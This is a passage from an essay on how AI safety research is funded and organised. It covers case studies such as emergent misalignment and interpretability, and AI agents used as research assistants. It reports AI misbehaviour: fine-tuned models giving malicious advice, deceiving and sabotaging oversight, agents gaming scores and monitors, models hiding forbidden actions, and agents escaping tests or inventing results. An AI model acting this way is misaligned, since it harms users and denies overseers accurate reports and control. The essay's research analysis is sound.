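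The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. An American professor would need many ordinary computing grants to raise even a small part of that sum. A single rich funder can therefore spare a lead scientist most of the fundraising that Yue and colleagues complain about. Raising money from several funders takes more work but is safer. The nonprofit FAR.AI did this and, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, values the independence it gains.

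The main danger of concentrated funding is that the funder may end up choosing the research questions. Even a researcher with no staff or management duties may avoid a subject that the only likely funder dislikes. Coefficient usually finds projects through its own enquiries instead of waiting for applications. This saves researchers from writing proposals, but anyone it overlooks may have few other sources of funding.

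Concentration could also encourage the funded model indirectly, because grantmakers are short of staff. Coefficient seems to have about 30 people working on AI safety grants, so to give away $1 billion in a year, each would have to give away about $33 million. That is about 55 grants per person at the Alignment Project's average of roughly $600,000 a grant. The Resolution grant alone covers nearly five people's share.

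No one has studied whether this pressure is changing what Coefficient funds. Its main AI fund had listed 46 grants for 2026 by the middle of the year, compared with 184 for all of 2025, but new grants may take months to appear. One way to relieve the pressure is to let recipients pass money on. Resolution has a small budget for this in its grant and plans to spend part of it on alignment research by people outside the organisation.

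## What small teams and independent researchers have contributed to AI safety

Yue and colleagues credit small groups with opening new directions that larger teams then develop. We can test this on a few AI safety results by asking who had the idea, who paid, and who took it further, as the Impact Project did for software tools. We also ask how many people the work took and what access they needed. We picked well-known successes, so these cases can't show how often small teams succeed. Grants also seem to have funded most of the small teams, directly or through a nonprofit or university, so the cases are poor evidence about research without funding.

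### Emergent misalignment

Developers adapt a language model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Researchers at Truthful AI, the Berkeley nonprofit that Evans founded, made this discovery by accident while studying how much models know about themselves, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They had fine-tuned models to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, and one then described its own approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking". Next they fine-tuned a model on insecure code. It rated the security of its code at 15 out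 of 100 and its own alignment at 40, so they began to wonder if it really was misaligned. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist in Warsaw, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. But it gave malicious answers when they asked it harmless questions. For example, it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze.

In each of the training set's 6,000 examples, a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. The main model was GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time. After fine-tuning, it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026),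 a press release for the version of the study in *Nature*. On a larger set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers only 5.9% of the time.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk from April 2025, Evans described the control experiments. Models fine-tuned on secure code showed no misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code showed practically none when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as needing it for teaching. This control is the most informative because it suggests that the flaws in the code matter less than the apparent intention to deceive the user. A third comparison was with a "jailbroken" model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

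Evans offered a partial explanation. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-behaved one to give a novice sabotaged code, so each step of training can make the examples more probable by making the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could fit the examples by becoming malicious only about code, but the training data contains no examples of good behaviour on other subjects, so nothing stops the change from spreading to them.

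#### The follow-ups

Researchers at Imperial College London soon got a stronger effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Quanta Magazine reports that their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were more coherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its literature review that the effect also appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and that about the smallest adjustment fine-tuning allows can produce it.

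The main follow-up from a frontier lab was OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2025). It had nine authors, the same number as the *Nature* paper, but they had more access to OpenAI's models. They could examine the internal activity of GPT-4o, use some of its original training data, and experiment on versions that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders could do none of this with OpenAI's models, although any paying customer could fine-tune GPT-4o.

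They first showed that the problem extended beyond code. Training on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward is just a number and contains no malicious text for the model to copy.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler "features". From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misalignment, and identified the ten that had the most control over it. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned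 models behave better. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment.

One of their results suggests the danger is less general. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

By 2026 researchers could study the persona explanation without OpenAI's access. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a University of Bonn study, found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

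*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which blocking a small set of persona-related directions in the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. These directions overlapped with the ones that make the model act as an assistant, so the drop might have come from damage to the model. But the result was the same after the researchers removed the overlap.

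Other work is more sceptical. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a few good examples could cure a misaligned model almost immediately. Much of this effect came from differences in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. This is a reason to be careful with claims of quick cures, including OpenAI's. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers. OpenAI's grader was stricter than the one Betley's team used, so rates from different teams aren't directly comparable.

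### The logit lens

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced one of its standard tools in a 2020 post called *interpreting GPT*. The post names no funder, and the work needed only GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had made public.

GPT-2 predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The largest version has 48 layers, each of which passes a list of 1,600 numbers to the next. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a score, called a logit, for each of 50,257 possible tokens. The blogger applied the same calculation to the lists from the middle layers, and the results often made sense as early guesses. For text ending in "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess at an earlier layer was "oreceptor". In later layers it became "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive".

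The post warns that the lens shows only part of what is going on. It improved after publication because two readers suggested comparing each layer with the model's input as well as its output. The new plots weakened a claim that the model discards its input almost immediately.

An online textbook chapter from the Bau Lab, a university research group, credits the blog post as the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model in this way. The method's main weakness was that it did not work well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, partly because different layers may represent the same thing differently. The researchers fixed this by training a small translator for each layer. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues cited the post when they listed the words most closely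 associated with each of their persona features.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens also reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A member of the company's fellowship programme presents an improved version in Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), published in *Circuits Updates*. It borrows a technique from a post on LessWrong, the forum where the logit lens appeared in 2020. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens have a similar purpose, but that doesn't prove that one led to the other. Vendors of version control software, for example, reinvented virtual workspaces without knowing about the earlier research.

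### How a small network learned modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37. Researchers at OpenAI had noticed that a small network learning this kind of task may memorise its training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly get them right, which they called "grokking". In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was doing.

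The network treats each number as an angle. To add a and b, it combines their angles, and then scores each possible answer c by calculating

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk / 113 and k is a whole number.

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum. But with a single value of k, some wrong answers score about 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wrong answer that scores high for one value usually scores low for others, so the right answer has clearly the highest total.

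The evidence for this is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five components made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. They also tracked how the method developed during training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data and built the general method by about pass 9,400. Its answers to new problems suddenly improved only after that, as it shed what it had memorised. The new ability seemed abrupt but had been developing gradually for thousands of passes, which matters for safety because developers would like warning of dangerous abilities before they appear.

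Three of the five authors listed themselves as independent researchers, and the other two were at the University of California, Berkeley. Neel Nanda did most of the research himself. The network had only one layer, so the work needed very little computing power. This is as close to the hands-on model as any case here. But Nanda had worked at Anthropic, and the paper draws heavily on methods developed there. He thanks the company's interpretability team for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened".

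Most follow-ups studied other small networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts how researchers then found that some networks add by a different method, nicknamed "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock". Nanda and colleagues had warned that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures were specific to small networks and one task, and nobody has explained a frontier model nearly as completely as these small networks.

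### Work that needed a lab

Anthropic has come closest to doing so for parts of a commercial model's behaviour. Its March 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then on sale. The researchers trained a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and traced how the features affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. They judged that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

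The paper had more than 20 authors and depended on access that only Anthropic could give. Two months later the company released tools for doing the same with small open models. Participants in its fellowship programme led that project with the nonprofit Decode Research, so a smaller group made the large team's approach available to everyone else. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, lists later studies of how models perform a counting task and whether they can report on their own internal states.

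The two best-known lab teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. The Google DeepMind team that Nanda now runs announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it would stop pursuing ambitious reverse-engineering and choose practical safety problems where it had a comparative advantage. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. A lab can do such a study before releasing a model, when the result can still affect the release decision.

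Anthropic's interpretability team followed on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only their output may miss signs of trouble. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team still plans some basic research on how models think and generalise.

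Outsiders could use open models to take over more of the slow work of explaining networks completely, though Anthropic's low success rate with Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests this would be difficult.

### Who started the work and who developed it

| Result | Where the idea came from | Who paid | Authors | Access needed | Who took it further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Truthful AI, by accident | A nonprofit, presumably from grants | 9 | Paid fine-tuning of GPT-4o | OpenAI, universities and Anthropic's fellows |
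| Logit lens | A blogger | No known funder | 1 | GPT-2's public weights | Nonprofit, university and lab researchers |
| Modular addition | OpenAI noticed grokking; Nanda and colleagues explained it | Probably a mixture | 5 | A tiny network | Researchers studying other small networks |
| Circuit tracing | Anthropic | Anthropic | Over 20 | The internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic, its fellows and Decode Research |

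The logit lens fits the claimed division of labour best, since one person had the idea and larger groups made it more reliable. Emergent misalignment fits only in part. A nonprofit began the research and a frontier lab explained more of the effect, but their papers had the same number of authors, and much of the later work happened outside the labs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a two-author project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses emergent misalignment as a test case for tools that look for hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. In the work on modular addition and circuit tracing, the labs' contribution came first.

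Access explains these histories better than team size does. Small groups did well where a public model, a paid service or a very small network was enough. They also depended on the labs for data as well as models. For example, the insecure-code examples were adapted from data that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had used in 2024.

Freedom to choose the question may have mattered too. Truthful AI found emergent misalignment because it was asking whether models know their own tendencies, a question with no obvious commercial use. Labs fine-tune models all the time and could easily have found the same thing, but only if someone had asked a coding model about something unrelated to code, such as its views on humanity.

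### For and against working independently

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, makes an attractive case for independence in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He set his own research agenda, expected to earn about $90,000 that year and published most of his work on a forum. Each grant application took him about a day, and decisions usually came within a month or so, whereas the National Science Foundation aims for six months. Grants funded his career without requiring most of the fundraising that Yue and colleagues complain about. But Wentworth was successful, and people whose applications failed would probably describe the arrangement differently.

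In *Some advice on independent research* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, thought independence made sense for two kinds of people. The first were students whose main research lay elsewhere, and the second were people whose agenda no existing group would take on, if they could convince a funder. He named Wentworth and Nanda as examples of the second kind, and said such people should aim to become mentors eventually. Nanda has since joined a frontier lab. If the most successful independent researchers keep getting hired, counting those who are independent today will understate what independent researchers have contributed.

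A common objection to independent research is that it gets weak feedback. In a report for the Long-Term Future Fund, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Independent research*, Daniel Eth warned that the biggest danger for long-term independent researchers is that their work loses touch with a field's real concerns and has negligible value. They may also get too little feedback to improve their skills. Yue and colleagues worry that the heads of big laboratories lose touch in the same way, but independents do the research themselves, so hands-on work evidently doesn't prevent it.

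*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out a shared list of unsolved problems. Its 29 contributors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and several universities. An independent researcher who starts from such a list at least knows that other people want the answers. But choosing from someone else's list means giving up some of the freedom that made independence attractive.

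Money is the more immediate problem for beginners. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes a researcher who found it easier than expected to start contributing and, after a month, wanted to continue. A grant application then failed, and the researcher signed up with a food delivery service to cover the rent while waiting to hear from other funders.

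## AI agents as research staff

A researcher who can't afford to pay staff may still be able to get help from research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research tasks over many steps under human direction. Mockus and colleagues expected such agents to run experiments and draft papers in software engineering 10 to 20 years from now, but some AI safety researchers already use them this way.

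### Agents in the hiring rule

Under Rahmandad and Vakili's hiring rule, whether a scientist should hire staff depends on how productive the staff are and how much time it takes to advise and fund them. AI agents could change all of these factors. They get more productive as models improve, and the scientist pays for computing instead of a salary, but someone still has to direct them and check their work.

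Rahmandad and Vakili did not consider agents, so these figures are hypothetical. Suppose an agent does half as much useful research as the scientist, like the student in the earlier favourable case. Directing and checking it takes 4% of the scientist's time, or about an hour and a half a week, and finding the money to run it takes 1%. The scientist still spends 20% of their time raising money for equipment, which here means computing for experiments.

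| | Best number of staff or agents | Output relative to working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Students, as in the base case | 4 | 2.1 |
| Agents | 16 | 6.3 |
| Agents that cost nothing to run | 20 | 7.5 |
| Agents that take half as long to direct and check | 27 | 9.5 |
| Agents that do twice as much but take twice as long to direct and check | 9 | 6.9 |

Halving the time the scientist spends directing and checking agents helps more than making the agents free. As the last row shows, better agents may not help much if they also leave the scientist with more to check. Once agents are cheap, output depends mainly on how much useful work the scientist gets per hour of supervision.

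AI agents are not always cheap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training. An agent running nonstop for a year at that rate would cost about $193,000, roughly what a typical National Science Foundation computing project receives annually.

Checking can also take much longer than an hour and a half a week. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three cases from the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read through them often misunderstood what had happened. The agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores, and nobody could easily predict when.

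The hiring model counts only output, so it leaves out the harm from mistakes the scientist misses. In AI safety, that harm could be great. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents' errors could lead researchers to believe a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the research. Safety researchers should therefore spend more time checking than they would if they only wanted to publish as much as possible.

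### Research with a score to improve

The best evidence of what agents can do in safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to "jailbreak" prompts, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

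Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, choose a method, and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results from it. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful data-centre processor, to train the model.

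Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five tests. They scored a method on each test by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed, so raising a result from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

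The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

#### The comparison with researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

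The comparison favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods per failure and got a score for each, while the researchers submitted ideas without seeing how they performed. The best agent score may also be partly luck, since the highest of 150 noisy results tends to be too high. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how productive an agent is relative to a scientist, because a scientist would normally run an experiment and improve the idea.

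An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processor, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. Agents would be a cheap way to try many ideas, even if each agent's ideas were much worse than a researcher's.

Human direction didn't help either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. This suggests a scientist could spend very little time directing agents on a problem like this. But people had already chosen the ten failures, picked and validated the tests, and written the rules. This preparation took a lot of work, but adding agents doesn't increase it much, which favours running many agents once the tests exist.

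Another AI model did much of the checking too. It flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, but these are just the cases the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The agents also explored a narrow range of methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts followed the same approach from a 2023 paper, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. Yue and colleagues worry that funded laboratories narrow a field's methods by preferring those that are sure to work, and agents trying to maximise a score might do the same. But this can be changed, and when Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the agents scored at least as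 well on the tests. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

### Choosing what to study

Most research doesn't come with a score. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from conceptual work, such as deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. As frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, people would still have to decide which scores matter even if agents took over every task that has one.

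In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge which safety research is worth doing. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then paired up to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other, and a model has to pick the preferred proposal.

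The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and the others did no better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would be right 77% of the time.

The test is small and its labels are uncertain. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 60% or more about one time in 30. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions, and agreement reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues kept just the clearest cases. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the people could discuss their answers and the models couldn't. The reply conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, much less than a careful supervisor would.

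Fable 5 may also have better judgment than its overall score suggests. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to.

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 experts eight open-ended problems in AI development and measured how well they designed experiments. A separate agent wrote the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best expert's score with less than half the compute, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. The compute estimate is imprecise and ranges from slightly more efficient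 than the experts to more than four times as efficient.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. Ordinary research work is also harder to delegate to models than these tests suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

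In terms of the hiring rule, then, agents are probably very productive on problems with a reliable score and much less productive at choosing problems. The version of Rahmandad and Vakili's model in which only the scientist can design the research may now be more realistic, though agents already do some of that design work.

### Whether small groups or frontier labs benefit

One researcher with agents may now be able to do work that once required a laboratory with paid staff. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) asked an agent to restore safe behaviour to an open model that had been altered so that it no longer refused harmful requests. The agent worked for 12 hours on one graphics processor, generating training examples and testing the results. Two people could run this experiment without a large grant or any staff. Chen and colleagues were also a small team,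 with three people, but they had Anthropic's resources.

But if anyone can use agents, the scarce input may become computing power instead of people, and frontier labs have far more of it than anyone else. Rahmandad and Vakili's formula shows how much this could matter. If two groups have the same labour but one has ten times as much computing for experiments, its output is 10^(1 − α) times as large, where 1 − α is equipment's share in producing research:

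- With a share of 4%, the better-equipped group produces 1.1 times as much.
- With the base case's 20%, it produces 1.6 times as much.
- With 50%, it produces 3.2 times as much.

The first figure uses the 4% of research costs that American computer science departments spent on equipment in the mid-2010s. At that time, a professor with good students could compete with a much richer laboratory. The 50% is hypothetical, but in a field that spent that share on equipment, good staff or agents would make up for much less of the difference in funding.

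In the formula, α is fixed, so cheaper labour doesn't change equipment's share. The share would rise if each idea needed more computing to test. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents tried 163 methods against deception. Training alone took half an hour of processor time per method, or about 80 hours in total. A group with one processor could not have kept five agents busy for 48 hours. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model has been working for days, so testing a fix could take far more computing than it does now.

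The computing budget also pays for the agents. If ten times the budget buys ten times as many agents and experiments, output is ten times as large for any value of α, provided the group can check all the work. Unlike a researcher working alone, frontier labs can hire people to do the checking.

Labs also have private models to experiment on. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data closed 65% of the safety gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Researchers outside the company would have needed access to the unfinished model to do this.

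AI agents could plausibly reduce a big university laboratory's advantage over a lone researcher, since much of that advantage comes from having staff, and at the same time increase a frontier lab's advantage over both. Small groups would do best on questions they can study with small models, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition, and worst on questions that need long experiments with large models.

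### Whether directing agents is hands-on research

In the example with 16 agents, the scientist spends 64% of the time directing and checking them, 16% raising money to run them, and 20% raising money for equipment, which leaves no time for hands-on research. In this model, that is an extreme case of funded research.

In other ways it looks more like hands-on research. The scientist has no payroll, and nobody's career depends on finishing the project, so a bad idea is easy to drop. The scientist can also stay close to the work by reading the model's answers, inspecting the code and rerunning surprising experiments. Reading only the agents' summaries puts the scientist in much the same position as a laboratory head who hasn't touched a working system in ten years, and they may miss whatever the summaries leave out. An agent told to improve a model's coding score might never have asked the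 unrelated questions that led Truthful AI to discover emergent misalignment.

Agents could also worsen the training problem that the essay raises. In the example, an hour spent on agents yields four times as much research as an hour spent on students, so a scientist who followed the hiring rule would take no students. Agents are best at running experiments on a problem someone else has chosen, which is also how many students start to learn research. Fewer people might then learn to choose problems, the part of research that agents still do badly.

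## Whether the case for a mix carries over to AI safety

Applied to AI safety, the case for a mix becomes an argument by analogy. A reasonable version is:

1. Software engineering got lasting results from several ways of organising research, and any one of them alone would have produced less.
2. The reason is that its problems vary a lot, and nobody could tell beforehand which kind of group would solve which problem.
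3. AI safety's problems vary in the same way.
4. AI safety therefore also needs several ways of organising research.

The third premise looks sound. AI safety includes mathematics that one person can do at a desk, experiments on tiny networks, tests of commercial models, and policy. A group that is good at one of these may be useless at another.

A more general argument for a mix doesn't depend on software engineering. In *Structural Diversity in Science*, cwagen picks out an idea from Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu's essay on improving science, that science benefits from having many differently structured groups. A problem that is easy in one setting may be nearly impossible in another, and scientists often don't know in advance which setting a problem needs. Universities mostly offer one setting, a professor with 5 to 30 students and postdocs. The students have to graduate and need first-author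 papers, so cwagen estimates that most projects have to take ten person-years or less. Adding more professors with groups like this doesn't help with a project that takes 100 person-years.

This argument supports large organised projects as much as small groups. Its examples include the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, which small groups working separately could not have carried out. AI safety research outside the labs may well have too few large projects, since fellowships there last a few months and many grants go to individuals.

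The analogy is weaker on three points the premises leave out: how much time the field has, how quickly researchers learn whether their methods work, and what equipment they need.

### Less time

If safety research took as long to reach products as middleware did, 15 to 20 years, work started in 2026 would come into use between 2041 and 2046. Many AI safety researchers expect dangerously capable systems long before then, and some expect them within a few years. If they are right, safety research equivalent to Moss's thesis on nested transactions would arrive too late.

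The lag may be shorter in AI safety, though. Middleware depended on industry standards and on many companies building products around them, which took time, while a safety method only needs a handful of labs to adopt it. OpenAI published its explanation of emergent misalignment four months after Betley and colleagues reported the effect. This suggests that the labs notice useful outside work quickly, although a follow-up paper is far from a method that a company relies on.

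Whether a short deadline favours putting all the money on the most promising approach depends on how much a smaller budget reduces a project's chance of success. Suppose a fully funded approach takes five years and has a 20% chance of working. A field with 20 years could try four approaches in turn, with a 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%, chance that at least one works. A field with only five years would have to try all four at once to get the same chance.

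If the field can afford only one fully funded approach, it could instead split the money among four projects. If the fully funded approach has a 20% chance of working, the split does better when each project has more than about a 5.4% chance, since 1 − (1 − 0.054)^4 is about 20%. Each project therefore has to keep a little over a quarter of its chance of success on a quarter of the budget. Research on small networks probably can, but a project that has to train its own large models probably can't. A short deadline therefore strengthens the case for variety mainly where research is cheap.

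The calculation also assumes that the approaches fail independently. Four groups whose methods all depend on reading a model's written reasoning would fail together if models stopped writing it out.

### Slower feedback

A programmer who tries a new fuzzer may know by the end of the day whether it finds crashes. Other software practices are harder to judge. Researchers were still arguing about test-driven development 14 years after an early experiment, but programmers were using the practice throughout and could drop it if it annoyed them.

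Some safety methods get feedback like this. A developer can count how often a model flatters its users or complies with a jailbreak. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has recorded 44 cases in which the big developers' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from tests or invented results. Anyone with a method for preventing such behaviour can test it against cases like these.

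Rare failures are harder to study. Suppose an agent sabotages one task in 100,000. An outside team that tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would have about ten cases daily, if it could recognise them. So the company can learn things from ordinary use that outsiders would struggle to learn from tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which staff began limited use of a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

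Some failures may appear only in models more capable than today's, so researchers can't observe them yet and have to rely on arguments or on small imitations of the problem. Funders have to rely on experts' opinions. Yue and colleagues complain about elegant solutions to problems that never occur, and a safety researcher could spend years on such a solution without finding out that the problem isn't real.

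Slow feedback makes variety more valuable, because nobody can be confident about which approaches to drop, but it also helps bad projects survive, because nobody can show that they have failed. In software engineering, users eventually got rid of many bad ideas, such as the elaborate system models that programmers had to update by hand. As a partial substitute for this kind of feedback in AI safety, Necula (2026) proposes in *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research* that labs should routinely report what happens when they try outsiders' methods on their own models. This might reveal some confidential details, but even a one-line report that a method failed could save other people months of work.

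### Access to the models

Feldman needed only a weekend and a computer to write the first version of Make. Some safety research is nearly as cheap, but other questions require a frontier model, and what a researcher can learn depends on the type of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to the model itself, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a fourth category for everything around it:

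| Type of access | What the outsider can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability of each token |
| White-box | The model's full internal activity, with the ability to fine-tune it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs and the company's own records |

Greater access to a model can make some measurements much easier. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An outsider with black-box access would have to collect tens of thousands of answers to measure this. Someone who can see the probability of each token in that answer can multiply them together. The line between outside and inside access isn't completely clear, since companies sell some kinds of fine-tuning to anyone who pays. Truthful AI found emergent misalignment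 using this kind of access.

Outsiders usually get black-box access. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators tend to have days rather than weeks with a model. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that access also depends on the developer's goodwill. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the UK institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A bigger research budget would not have given the institute access.

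The analogy with software engineering is weakest on access to the systems being studied. Walter Tichy, at Purdue, could improve on Bell Labs' version control system without asking Bell Labs for anything. A mix of AI safety research organisations is worth less if most of them can't examine the systems that matter most.

### Who the practitioner is

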